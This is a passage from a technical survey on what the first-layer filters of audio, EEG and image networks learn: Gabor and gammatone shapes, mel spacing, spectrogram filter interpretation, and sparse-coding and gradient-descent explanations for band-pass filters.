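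This is probably because the second layer can directly combine only channels that are close together. If related frequencies are adjacent, one small kernel can detect a pattern that spans them. In wav2vec 2.0, every second-layer unit takes input from all the channels, so their order makes no difference, and the unsorted plot looks random.

This explanation may be incomplete, because the front end with 150 filters also leads into layers with 3×3 kernels, yet its channels show no such order. However, an intermediate layer there turns each filter's output into five features, which may weaken the kernels' effect on neighbouring filters.

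Filters can also be in order of frequency because they started that way. Zeghidour and colleagues found in 2021 that filters sorted by frequency at the start of training tended to stay sorted, and that forcing them to stay sorted made no difference to performance. This can't explain the order in the 2025 work, because those filters started out random.

### Why several filters share one frequency

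Filters in a flat step of a sorted matrix share a frequency, but they do different jobs if their phases differ. A filter's output for a steady tone is proportional to cos δ, where δ is the phase difference between the tone and the filter's own wave. The output is therefore zero at 90° and negative beyond that, and a ReLU then sets negative outputs to zero.

Conv-TasNet is a network that separates the voices of two people talking at once. In Ditter and Gerkmann's version, the filters are 16 samples long and move 8 samples at a time through audio with 8,000 samples per second. A 1,000 Hz tone completes exactly one cycle per move, so its phase relative to the filter is always the same. If the two are 90° out of phase, the output stays at zero for as long as the tone lasts. Adding a copy of the filter with its signs reversed doesn't help, because its output is zero too. With four filters at phases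 of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, at least one output always reaches 71% of the maximum.

Ditter and Gerkmann measured the benefit of more phases by giving Conv-TasNet a fixed gammatone bank with 24 centre frequencies. With 48 filters, one phase and its reverse at each frequency, the network improved the separation of the voices by 14.4 decibels. With 128 filters, which only added phases at the same frequencies, the improvement was 16.1 decibels.

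In Verma and Berger's network, the sorted matrix also has steps, which they attribute to phase. The network's 25-millisecond patches don't overlap, so a sound can begin anywhere within a patch. At a resolution of 40 Hz, there are 201 distinguishable frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz, and 2,048 filters could cover each about ten times.

Another solution is to build the phases into the network. A pair of filters a quarter of a cycle apart gives outputs proportional to cos δ and sin δ, and the sum of their squares is the same for every δ. Networks that use such pairs need only one pair per frequency. Each pair is often written as a single filter with complex weights.

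### How far the filters move from their starting values

*Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition* (Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues, 2017) used 40 such pairs, with each filter 400 samples long. The pairs started as Gabor functions spaced evenly on the mel scale from 64 to 8,000 Hz, and training could change every weight. After training, the centre frequencies still largely followed the mel scale, but the bandwidths varied much more. Several filters had developed a sharp attack and a slow decay, like gammatones.

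Training also changed the filter pairs. Zeghidour and colleagues measured how far each pair had drifted from a perfect quarter-cycle pair, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (effectively a single real filter), and found an average of 0.26. Even though training altered the filters, their centre frequencies stayed where they were, perhaps because the mel scale suits speech or because training rarely moves a filter far in frequency.

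Starting from random filters could help decide between these explanations. In the 2017 study, the error in recognising speech sounds rose from 20.3% to 31.7% with a random start, but that run also randomised the layer that averages each filter's output over time. In *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* (Zeghidour, Usunier and colleagues, 2018), the averaging layer kept its standard shape, and a random start did as well as a Gabor start, with word recognition errors of 5.7% and 6.1%. Similar accuracy doesn't show that both sets of filters ended up on the same scale.

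Some networks restrict the shape of the filters, which makes their movement easier to follow. In SincNet, which Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) introduced in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, each filter has only two adjustable numbers, the lower and upper limits of its band, f₁ and f₂. The weights follow from

```
g(n) = 2f₂ · sinc(2πf₂·n) − 2f₁ · sinc(2πf₁·n),   sinc(x) = sin(x)/x
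```

and a fixed window smooths the ends. A layer of 80 filters, each 251 samples long, needs 160 numbers instead of 20,080. Its plots are bound to look tidier than those of an ordinary network, whose filters Ravanelli and Bengio describe as noisy and sometimes sensitive to several bands. The tidiness comes from the formula, so only the positions and widths of the bands can show what training did.

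Ravanelli and Bengio trained SincNet to identify speakers, with its filters initially spaced on the mel scale, and then summed the frequency responses of all the filters. The sum peaks near the pitch of the voice, near 500 Hz, and between 900 and 1,400 Hz. The two higher peaks match typical resonances of the vocal tract in vowels. A mel-spaced bank would not be expected to peak at these frequencies, so the filters seem to have adapted to the task. Plotting the summed response before and after training on the same axes would be stronger evidence than their comparison with an ordinary network.

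LEAF, the front end that Zeghidour and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses Gabor filters and lets training adjust only the centre frequency and bandwidth of each. After training on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds, the centre frequencies remained close to their starting values on the mel scale, which is based on human hearing. The main changes were at the ends of the range; for example, the lowest filter was at 60 Hz rather than 100 Hz. *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* (2024) found no appreciable change in the filters across three tasks, and only the layer that compresses loudness seemed to learn anything. In *Adaptive Representations of Sound for Automatic Insect Recognition* (2023), most filters also stayed near the mel curve, although there is no obvious reason why a scale based on human hearing should suit insect sounds.

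Several of these papers suggest that the filters stay put because the mel scale is already close to the best choice. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) tested this in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn* by starting LEAF's filters from four spacings: even in hertz, mel, bark (another scale based on hearing) and random. They trained each version to detect speech in noise and to identify 397 bird species. They measured how far each filter moved by comparing its frequency response before and after training, using a distance that is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that don't overlap.

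| Start | Speech: distance moved | Speech: AUC | Birds: distance moved | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even in hertz | 0.07 | 0.858 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.840 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.846 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.759 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a moment of speech a higher score than a moment without speech. On the speech task, the filters that started evenly spaced moved least and gave the best results, although they should have moved towards the mel scale if that scale were the best choice. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the training method is at fault, since a successful search would reach similar performance from every start. The distances for birds are larger, but the overall shape of the bank changed noticeably only after the random start, when it became more evenly spaced. The distance measure also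 exaggerates small shifts in narrow filters, because moving such a filter by its own width removes most of the overlap.

The shape of a Gabor filter may explain part of the problem. Suppose a filter's response falls to half its peak at 50 Hz from its centre frequency. A tone 300 Hz away is six times as far, so the response to it is 2⁻³⁶ of the peak, less than a ten-billionth. Gradient descent adjusts a filter according to the sounds that affect its output, so a tone that far away barely moves the filter, even if it is useful. A filter with random weights responds at least a little to most frequencies, so more tones can change it during training. That could be why the random filters in the 2025 speech front end developed into a gammatone-like bank while LEAF's narrow filters hardly moved.

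The training task also affects the learned filters. Yadav and Zeghidour (2022), in *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, trained LEAF and SincNet on AudioSet. When the networks learned from labels, the filters' centre frequencies stayed close to whichever scale they started on. When the networks instead learned to match two segments of the same recording, LEAF's filters moved much further and ended up almost evenly spaced in hertz.

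In a later test on spoken commands, the self-supervised LEAF scored 76.1% with one kind of random initialisation and 75.0% with a mel initialisation. Accuracy varied by up to three points between runs, so the gap is too small to favour either. The filters' movement during training is more informative, because it shows that they can leave the mel scale when the training signal is strong enough.

A mel-like spacing after training is therefore weak evidence about sound if the filters started on the mel scale. Gammatone-like filters learned from random starting weights are much better evidence, as are results from methods that don't use a recognition task. In 2002, Michael Lewicki applied independent component analysis to short pieces of natural sound. According to *The Efficient Coding of Speech*, brief environmental sounds such as breaking branches gave filters confined in both time and frequency,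 while animal calls gave long waves confined only in frequency. Speech and a mixture of the two sound types both gave filters close to those measured in the auditory nerves of mammals.

Filters learned from speech match those of the mammalian inner ear closely but not exactly. *Fine-grained statistical structure of speech* reports that frequency selectivity (centre frequency divided by bandwidth) grows roughly as centre frequency to the power 0.7–0.8 in the learned filters and 0.6 in the ear. Doubling the centre frequency therefore widens the learned filters by about 15–23% and the ear's by about 32%.

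The learned filters also depend on the recordings. Terashima and Furukawa (2018), in *Revisiting efficient coding of natural sounds in the environment*, reproduced Lewicki's match to auditory nerve filters with clean recordings of voices. Voices recorded in natural surroundings or with simulated echoes gave much sharper filters than those in the auditory nerve. This is awkward for efficient coding theory, because people usually hear voices with echoes.

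### Filters over time and electrodes

The same plots work for other signals that vary over time. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, so a filter can have weights for both time and electrodes. *EEGNet* (2016) presents a small network that first applies a set of filters over time, then gives each of them its own small set of filters over the electrodes.

For a task based on the brain's movement-related rhythms, the time filters are 32 samples long at 128 samples per second, so each spans a quarter of a second. A filter's frequency in hertz is therefore the number of cycles in its plot multiplied by four. A filter with three cycles responds to about 12 Hz, and one with eight cycles to about 32 Hz. The frequency resolution is 128/32 = 4 Hz, which is enough to separate these two rhythms but not 12 Hz from 13 Hz.

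Below each waveform, the paper shows its electrode filters as maps of the head, with colour indicating each electrode's weight. A head map is better than a row of bars because, as Dixen, Heinrich and Burelli (2026) note in *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal*, electrodes have no meaningful order along a line. The map shows how strongly the unit weighs each electrode, not where in the brain the signal comes from.

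EEGNet has no nonlinear function between the two steps, so a time filter and an electrode filter together act as one filter over time and electrodes. Each weight in the combined filter is the product of an electrode's weight and a time sample's weight. With 22 electrodes and 32 time samples, the combined filter has 704 weights, but 22 + 32 = 54 numbers determine them, so one waveform and one head map describe it completely. A filter with 704 independent weights could have a different waveform at every electrode, and would need a plot with 22 rows.

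Dixen and colleagues compared networks that learn time and electrode filters separately with networks that learn the combined filters directly. Each electrode filter in the separate version draws on all 40 time filters, so both versions can represent the same combined filters. The two versions were equally accurate at recognising which movement a person was imagining, but their internal activity was very different. As with LEAF, how the designers set up the filters influenced what the network learned.

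## Filters learned from spectrograms

A spectrogram combines time with frequency, which has a natural order, unlike the electrodes in the EEG filters. A filter learned from a spectrogram is therefore a small image that researchers can plot and fit as they would a filter from AlexNet. Interpreting the image takes more care because its two axes measure different things.

### Time and frequency are not interchangeable

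*Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) describes how the speech recogniser Whisper computes its spectrograms. Whisper cuts a recording into 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds and takes the Fourier transform of each. It then adds up the energy in overlapping bands spaced on the mel scale and takes the logarithm of each total. Each window becomes a column, called a frame, and each band a row.

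An edge in a photograph is still an edge after a quarter turn, but the same turn changes the sound that a pattern in a spectrogram represents. A vertical line is a click, with energy at all frequencies at one moment, and a quarter turn makes it a steady tone. Mirroring a pattern from left to right reverses the sound in time, so a rising whistle becomes a falling one.

Moving a pattern sideways in a spectrogram changes only when the sound happens, but moving it up changes its pitch. The effect of moving it up also depends on whether the frequency axis is logarithmic or linear. A 200 Hz note usually also has energy at its harmonics, such as 400, 600 and 800 Hz. On a logarithmic axis, moving the pattern up by an octave doubles all four frequencies and gives a 400 Hz note with its harmonics in the right places. On a linear axis, moving it up by 100 Hz gives 300, 500, 700 and 900 Hz, but a 300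 Hz note has harmonics at 600, 900 and 1,200 Hz.

Slizovskaia, Gómez and Haro (2019) point out in *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features* that this difference between the axes limits the use of image-explanation methods on spectrograms. The difference also affects the choice of filter shape. *Full-Frequency Temporal Patching and Structured Masking for Enhanced Audio Classification* (2025) reviews several studies in which long horizontal, vertical or rectangular filters worked better than square ones.

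### Gabor parameters in acoustic units

A Gabor fit gives a spectrogram filter's frequency f in cycles per pixel and the direction θ in which its wave varies. Two other numbers describe the matching sound better. Temporal modulation is how many times per second the energy rises and falls, and spectral modulation is how many peaks there are per octave:

```
temporal modulation = f · |cos θ| · frames per second
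spectral modulation = f · |sin θ| · bins per octave
sweep speed         = temporal modulation / spectral modulation
```

Suppose the frames are 10 milliseconds apart, each octave has 12 bins, and a filter's wave repeats every 20 frames along a row and every 12 bins up a column. Twenty frames last 0.2 seconds, so the temporal modulation is 5 Hz. Twelve bins make an octave, so the spectral modulation is 1 cycle per octave. Each stripe crosses one octave in 0.2 seconds, so it sweeps 5 octaves per second.

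The Gabor fit would give an f of 0.097 and a θ of 59° or −59°. If frequency increases upwards, the positive angle corresponds to a falling sweep and the negative angle to a rising one. Many plotting programs put the first row of an array at the top. If that row holds the lowest frequency, the plot is upside down and rising sweeps appear to fall.

The angle has no acoustic meaning by itself. With frames 20 milliseconds apart, the same sweep would have an angle of 40° instead of 59°. A histogram of orientations therefore depends on the settings of the spectrogram as well as on the filters.

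On a mel axis, the conversion from bands to octaves depends on frequency. The octave from 200 to 400 Hz spans 226 mels, and the octave from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz spans 694. If 128 bands divide the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz evenly in mels, those octaves contain about 10 and 31 bands. A wave that repeats every 12 bands has 0.85 cycles per octave in the lower octave and 2.6 in the upper one. At a temporal modulation rate of 5 Hz, it sweeps at 5.9 and 1.9 octaves per second. A convolutional filter is applied at every frequency position, so it has no single value in cycles per octave, and cycles per mel band is the safer unit.

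### Onsets, tones, sweeps and harmonic stacks

Three common patterns fit into 3×3 filters. Here time runs to the right and frequency upwards:

```
onset          steady tone     rising sweep
-1   0   1     -1  -1  -1      -1  -1   2
-1   0   1      2   2   2      -1   2  -1
-1   0   1     -1  -1  -1       2  -1  -1
```

Each input here is 1 along a line and 0 elsewhere. The onset filter outputs 3 when a click reaches its right column, and 0 for a steady tone because each of its rows sums to zero. The tone filter outputs 6 for a tone in its middle row and 0 for a click. The sweep filter outputs 6 for a line that rises along its diagonal, and 0 for a tone, a click or a line that falls along the other diagonal.

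A taller filter is needed to match a harmonic stack, the set of horizontal stripes formed by a note and its harmonics. On a linear frequency axis the stripes are evenly spaced, so a Gabor function without temporal modulation can match them. On a logarithmic axis with 12 bins per octave, the gaps between stripes shrink from 12 bins to 7, 5 and 4, so no single wave fits.

### What the logarithm does to the weights

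Taking logarithms makes an onset filter measure ratios. With the weights (−1, 1) on raw energy, a rise from 1 to 10 gives an output of 9, and a rise from 100 to 1,000 gives 900. With natural logarithms, both give 2.3. Turning up the volume adds the same amount to every cell of the log spectrogram, so it doesn't change the output of a filter whose weights sum to zero. A microphone that weakens some frequencies shifts whole rows, which changes the tone filter's output but not the onset filter's. The disadvantage of logarithms is that small fluctuations in quiet background noise can affect the output as much as large changes in loud sounds.

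Normalisation changes how to read negative weights. Yamamoto and Okusa (2025), in *AaSP*, subtract a mean of −7.1 from every log energy and divide by a standard deviation of 4.1. An average cell becomes 0, and a nearly silent cell with a log energy of −15.3 becomes −2. A weight of −0.5 on that silent cell adds 1 to the output. A dark region in the plot therefore marks where below-average energy raises the unit's output. On raw energy, which is never below zero, a negative weight can only lower the output.

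Using one mean and one standard deviation for all the cells changes the size of the weights in a filter plot but not their pattern. Normalising each band separately rescales each row, so the weights need the same conversion as those of separately scaled colour channels.

### Features learned from speech, and neurons

Neuroscientists plot auditory neurons the same way. A neuron's *spectrotemporal receptive field* (STRF) is the pattern of weights on a spectrogram that best predicts its firing. According to *Time-Frequency Scattering Accurately Models Auditory Similarities Between Instrumental Playing Techniques* (2020), the simplest way to measure it is to play varied sounds and average the stretches of spectrogram that come before the neuron's spikes.

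Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012), in *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, tested whether sparse coding of speech gives similar patterns. They cut spectrograms of speech in about 30 languages into 216-millisecond pieces, with 256 frequencies spaced logarithmically from 100 to 4,000 Hz. They reduced each piece from 6,400 values to 200 whitened principal components, which kept over 93% of the variance, and trained models with between 100 and 800 elements. They reversed the whitening before plotting the elements, which is the right conversion because a sparse coding model adds its elements together to rebuild the input instead of using them as weights.

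The 100-element model learned harmonic stacks, onsets, formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) and small checkerboards of high and low energy. It used the checkerboards most often and the stacks least often. Larger models added more complicated shapes. These included diagonal stripes with dark flanks that resemble the Gabor patches learned from photographs, but most of the features looked little like Gabor functions.

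The checkerboards show how a Gabor fit can mislead. A checkerboard is a wave in time multiplied by a wave in frequency, and

cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a − b) + ½ cos(a + b),

so it is also the sum of a rising and a falling sweep. A Gabor function can match only one of them. If the checkerboard has several cycles in each direction, the best fit misses about half the squared weight and reports a sweep direction that the filter doesn't have.

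Singular value decomposition, the method used earlier to separate colour from pattern, can distinguish a checkerboard from a long sweep. A checkerboard is *separable*, meaning that it needs only one term, a time pattern multiplied by a frequency pattern. A long sweep needs two terms of roughly equal size. *Idealized Computational Models for Auditory Receptive Fields* cites measurements in which about 60% of neurons in the cat inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the midbrain, had separable receptive fields. The other neurons had receptive fields that were tilted or had several excitatory and inhibitory regions.

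Carlson and colleagues compare some of their elements with STRFs from gerbils, cats, rats and bats, and the resemblance is often close. But they picked the examples by eye, and with up to 800 elements to choose from, some good matches are likely. Their comparison of modulations is stronger evidence because it covers a whole set of elements. In the 800-element model, elements with fast temporal modulation tend to have low spectral modulation, as neurons in the inferior colliculus do. A 100-element model trained on a simulation of the inner ear lacked this trade-off, but the two models differed in both size and input, so it's unclear which difference was responsible.

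The signs in the plots also depend on a display rule. Carlson and colleagues inverted the colours of any element with negative skewness, meaning that its most extreme values were mostly negative. Inverting an onset makes it look like the end of a sound, so the rule can determine whether an element appears to show an onset or an end.

An STRF is only a linear approximation of a neuron's response, so a learned filter could match an STRF perfectly and still miss much of what the neuron does. *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* found that, in squirrel monkeys, features from intermediate layers of speech-recognition networks predicted most neurons' activity much better than STRFs did.

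### Training the Gabor parameters directly

In *Learning spectro-temporal representations of complex sounds with parameterized neural networks*, Riad, Karadayi and colleagues (2021) built the Gabor function into the first layer. Each filter covers 9 of 64 mel bands and 111 frames, or 1.1 seconds. An unrestricted filter of that size has 999 weights, but here training adjusts only four numbers per filter: the frequency and direction of the wave, and the envelope's widths in time and frequency.

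Restricting the filters to Gabor functions helped in detecting speech in recordings of meetings. The error rate was 5.8%, compared with 8.0% for unrestricted filters that started at random and 7.9% for unrestricted filters that started as Gabor functions. But the Gabor layer did worse than SincNet at recognising speakers, with an error rate of 6.4% against 3.9%, perhaps because it made harmonics harder to learn. Gabor filters also scored slightly lower than ordinary 3×3 filters at classifying city sounds (82% against 84%).

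As with SincNet, only the distribution of the parameters can show what training did. In every task, most filters had low temporal and spectral modulations, and few had high values of both. The distributions for two speech-detection datasets were the most alike. The distribution for speaker recognition was fairly close to them, and the one for zebra finch calls was far from the rest. These differences suggest that the filters adapted to the sounds, although plots of the starting values would strengthen the evidence.

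Riad and colleagues report that the filters learned from speech have modulations similar to those measured in the human auditory cortex, but the similarity is uncertain because their units may be wrong. They give spectral modulation in cycles per octave, although their frequency axis is in mels, and count anything below 0.08 as low. At 0.08 cycles per octave, one cycle would span 12.5 octaves, about twice the range from 100 to 8,000 Hz. The figures may instead be in cycles per mel band, which would make 0.08 equal to about 0.4 cycles per octave between 200 and 400 Hz and 1.25 between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz.

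They found no preference for rising or falling sweeps in speech detection, but slight preferences in the other tasks. The size of those preferences is unclear because their printed formula gives 0.5 for an even split, while their text treats 0 as an even split.

### Playing a music network's filters

Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, trained a network to sort short clips from 8,000 songs into ballads, dance music and hip-hop, and it reached 75% accuracy. Its first layer has 64 filters of 3×3 weights. The two filters they plot change quickly along the time axis and slowly along the frequency axis, so they detect onsets. Many others in the layer detect or suppress onsets in slightly different ways.

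The layer has few diagonal filters. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because percussion makes vertical lines and sustained notes make horizontal ones, while sounds that glide in pitch are relatively rare. The spectrogram grid may also contribute. Its frames are 23 milliseconds apart and its frequency bins 21.5 Hz apart, so a 45° line is a sweep of about 930 Hz per second. A glide of 200 Hz per second moves less than half a bin across the filter's three frames, so it looks like a steady tone.

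A spectrogram filter can't be played directly as sound the way a waveform filter can, because a spectrogram records energy and discards phase. Choi and colleagues get around this with a method they call auralisation. They feed a song into the network and trace one feature's activity back to a spectrogram containing the parts of the song that excited the feature. They then add the phase of the original recording and convert the result to sound.

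Listening helped the researchers identify patterns in the learned features. One feature, in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, picks out the kick drum. But the audio they heard is a filtered version of a particular song, and the phase borrowed from that song may make it sound more like the original instruments than the feature alone would. Repeating the conversion to audio with random phase would show how much the borrowed phase contributes.

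### Image filters in audio transformers

Some networks start with filters learned from photographs. *AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) introduced the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which takes its starting weights from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. It cuts a spectrogram of 128 mel bands into overlapping 16×16 patches. Its patch embedding has 768 filters of 256 weights, and each filter covers 160 milliseconds and an eighth of the bands.

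A colour image has three channels and a spectrogram has one, so an image filter's red, green and blue weights must be combined before it can be used on a spectrogram. Gong and colleagues say they average the weights, and describe this as equivalent to copying the spectrogram into all three channels. Copying is actually equivalent to adding the weights, which gives three times the average, and the blog post *Applying vision models to audio data* quotes AST code that adds them. Both methods keep only the brightness part of each filter. A black-and-white filter with 45° stripes then detects frequency sweeps, and is tuned to about 5 octaves per second near 1,000 Hz.

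Starting from image weights raised AST's score from 0.148 to 0.347 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with a set of 22,000 clips, and from 0.366 to 0.459 with 2 million. But the other layers also started with image weights, so these results don't show how much the embedding alone contributed. Without pre-training, patches covering all 128 bands and two frames did slightly better than square ones (0.154 against 0.143), but Gong and colleagues kept the squares because no image model with the taller patches was available to supply starting weights.

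Plots of the embedding before and after training on sound would show how much the filters change. Gong and colleagues include no such plots, and later papers mostly compare scores. *DINO-A* (2026), for example, reports that 8×8 patches score 0.7 percentage points higher than 16×16 ones on average. The smaller patches also give the network four times as many tokens, so the gain is weak evidence about the filters.

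Convolutional networks provide more direct evidence. Palanisamy, Singhania and Yao (2020), in *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification*, took DenseNet, an image classifier with four blocks of layers, and trained it further on 2,000 recordings of everyday sounds. The outputs of its early layers changed little. That alone doesn't show that image filters suit sound, since training can leave filters almost unchanged whether or not they suit the task, as it did with LEAF. But when Palanisamy and colleagues froze the first two blocks, accuracy fell by only 2–3%, so the features learned from photographs worked almost as well without further training. The blocks contain many layers, so the result doesn't apply to the first layer alone.

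They also fed DenseNet's three colour channels with spectrograms made from windows of 25, 50 and 100 milliseconds. This worked better in preliminary tests than using three copies of one spectrogram. A filter's "red" and "blue" weights then apply to different time resolutions, so colour contrasts in a plot of the filter would represent contrasts between short and long windows.

The spacing of the patches can also make a filter's output ambiguous. Yamamoto and Okusa note that patches 16 frames apart give only one output every 160 milliseconds, or 6.25 per second. Outputs at that rate can't correctly represent modulations above about 3.1 Hz, so the 5 Hz pattern from the worked example would look like 1.25 Hz in the output of a single unit. This effect, called aliasing, need not lose information, because 768 different filters can in principle preserve all 256 values in each patch.

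Yamamoto and Okusa designed an embedding that adds features for the affected modulations. In their own training setup, it raised accuracy on everyday sounds from 96.4% to 97.5%. Swapping it into an earlier system, EAT, with no other changes lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 92.9%.

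## Why training produces these filters

Both networks trained to name objects and methods that use no labels learn Gabor-like filters. These filters may well help a network recognise objects, but that can't be the only reason they appear. Researchers have looked for other reasons in the statistics of photographs, the arithmetic of convolution and the way gradient descent changes weights.

### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

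To rebuild each patch of a photograph from only a few learned patterns, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, minimise a cost with two parts. Leaving out a scaling constant, one version is

```
cost = Σ (patch − rebuilt patch)² + β · Σ log(1 + aᵢ²)
rebuilt patch = a₁·φ₁ + a₂·φ₂ + ...
```

Each φ is a pattern and each a is the amount of it in the patch. The first sum is the reconstruction error over all the pixels. For the same total of squared amounts, the second sum is larger when that total is spread over more patterns, and β sets the weight of this sum. For example, two amounts of 1 add 2 log 2 = 1.39 to the second sum, while a single amount of √2 adds only log 3 = 1.10.

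Olshausen and Field whitened ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, removed the highest frequencies, and took 16×16 patches from the results. After training on about 400,000 patches, nearly all of the 192 learned patterns were localised, oriented and band-pass. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves and their average length-to-width ratio was 1.3. The paper's figures for simple cells are about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of 2.

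The method has no built-in bias towards Gabor functions. Olshausen and Field also ran it on three sets of artificial images, made from a few bright pixels, a few waves across the whole patch, or a few Gabor functions. In each case, it recovered the components used to make the images. The localised stripes it learns from photographs must therefore reflect something in the photographs.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained similar filters with independent component analysis (ICA). Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation because it means that one output gives no information about another. Their method passes each filter's output through an S-shaped function and adjusts the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the results, which measures how evenly they spread over all possible combinations. Outputs that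 partly duplicate each other leave many combinations unused, so raising the entropy tends to make the outputs independent.

The data were 17,595 whitened patches of 12×12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most of the 144 filters came out localised and oriented. Bell and Sejnowski compared them with two other sets of 144 filters that whiten the same patches, one from PCA and one from ZCA. They measured each set's excess kurtosis, which for an output s with mean zero is

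E[s⁴] / E[s²]² − 3,

where E denotes an average over patches. It is zero for a Gaussian distribution and positive when the output is usually near zero but occasionally extreme. The average was 10.04 for the ICA filters, 4.5 for ZCA and 3.74 for PCA.

Most of the ICA filters were very thin edge detectors and lacked the range of scales seen in sparse coding filters. Part of the difference came from how the images were prepared. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on the photographs that Olshausen had filtered, it produced Gabor patches at several scales. Neither method's filters closely matched Ringach's monkey neurons in shape, but both methods show that photographs and a general statistical goal are enough to produce localised stripes. An object classifier has no such goal, so its filters need a further explanation.

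### Does convolution itself favour stripes?

In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Isma Hadji and Richard Wildes argue that these filters result from the network's architecture. Convolution turns a pure wave into another wave of the same frequency. Such waves are called eigenfunctions of convolution, and they are a convenient way to describe what a convolutional layer does. But a network must also represent where features are, so Hadji and Wildes limit the wave to a fading window, which gives a Gabor function if the window is Gaussian. If the argument is right, such filters should appear in every convolutional layer, whatever the images and the training method.

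However, the fact about waves is true of every filter, including one made of random static. It describes inputs that keep their form when they pass through a layer, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. Hadji and Wildes's further claim, that training pushes a layer's filters to span the inputs (together they can represent any patch), doesn't give one either, because 121 filters with one non-zero weight each also span all the grey patches of 11×11 pixels. The limited size of a filter doesn't explain the fading. A filter's window is a square with hard edges, and many of AlexNet's stripes fade out before they reach those edges.

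Hadji and Wildes tested their prediction by fitting Gabor-like functions to all the convolutional filters in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in the later ones. These are root-mean-square errors, apparently in the same units as the weights, so a layer of small weights will have small errors even if the fits are poor. If the typical weight were 0.01, fitting zero everywhere would give an error of 0.01. Most of the later filters also have only nine weights in each channel, which makes them easier to fit. Without the errors for random filters of the same size and strength for comparison, the results are weak evidence that the later layers are Gabor-like.

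Linsker's network, which developed oriented filters from random noise, is better evidence that photographs aren't necessary. Sparse coding and ICA show that convolution isn't necessary either, since both treat a patch as a list of pixels and never slide a filter across an image.

### A profile that hardly depends on the labels

Chowers and Weiss measured how consistent first layers are before trying to explain them. They describe a layer of K filters **w**₁, **w**₂, … by its energy profile. For each principal component **u**ᵢ of the image patches, this is

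eᵢ² = (1/K) · Σₖ (**w**ₖ · **u**ᵢ)².

Each eᵢ is the layer's root-mean-square response to one component, so the profile is like a frequency response for the whole layer. Filters of 3×3 pixels in three colours have 27 components, so we can compare two layers by correlating their profiles, each a list of 27 numbers.

Random starting weights give a nearly flat profile. After training, the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies and is almost uncorrelated with the starting profile. Two copies of the image classifier VGG11 with different starting weights had profiles that correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. Profiles correlated at 0.98 when the number of first-layer filters changed. The profiles of VGG11 and ResNet18 correlated less, at 0.80 to 0.92.

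One natural explanation is that intermediate frequencies are best for recognising objects, since high frequencies are noisy and low ones depend on the lighting. Chowers and Weiss tested this by training versions of VGG with their first-layer filters frozen at random values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the deeper versions performed almost as well as fully trained networks.

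That result depends partly on the size of the filters. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 values, and 64 random filters give 64 weighted sums of them, which is more than enough to work out all 27. The ReLU discards some of this information, but much of it survives. AlexNet's 96 filters can't preserve all 363 values of an 11×11 colour patch, so the choice of filters could matter more there. The experiment still shows that a small-filter network can reach a low error without the usual profile.

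In a second test, Chowers and Weiss assigned the training labels at random. A large network can memorise random labels, but no particular frequencies should help it do so. The profiles still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the true labels. This is slightly below the agreement between two runs with true labels, so the labels may have a small effect. Most of the profile must come from the images and the training method.

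### A formula from a linear network

To find out how, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network, with a single layer of filters and no nonlinear function. The network averages each filter's output over all positions in the image, then adds up the averages. Gradient descent reduces the squared difference between this total and the label.

Take one principal component with standard deviation λ across the training patches. Let m be the average filter's weight along that component, and let b be the average product of the component and the label. With constant factors left out, each training step replaces m with

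m − η(λ²m − b),

where η is the learning rate. If m starts at zero, then after t steps it is

m = b · (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ².

The theorem assumes that the labels are uncorrelated with each component. In an infinite dataset b would then be zero, but a finite one always contains chance correlations, and their typical size is proportional to λ. Replacing b with this typical size gives the energy profile

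e = c · (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ,

plus a random remainder from the starting weights. The constant c is the same for every component. The formula contains no property of the labels, which is why true and random labels should produce the same profile.

The table gives e for three components with variances λ² of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, using c = 1 and η = 0.1. In photographs, these components would correspond to a low, an intermediate and a high frequency.

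| Training steps | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.32 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 100 |

Early in training, the layer responds mainly to the strongest component. After 1,000 steps, that component has stopped growing, the weakest has hardly begun to grow, and the profile peaks at the middle one. In general, the peak is near the component whose variance is 1.26/(ηt), so it moves towards weaker components as training continues. After a million steps, e is 1/λ for all three components. Each component's contribution to the output then has standard deviation e · λ = 1, so the layer whitens its input.

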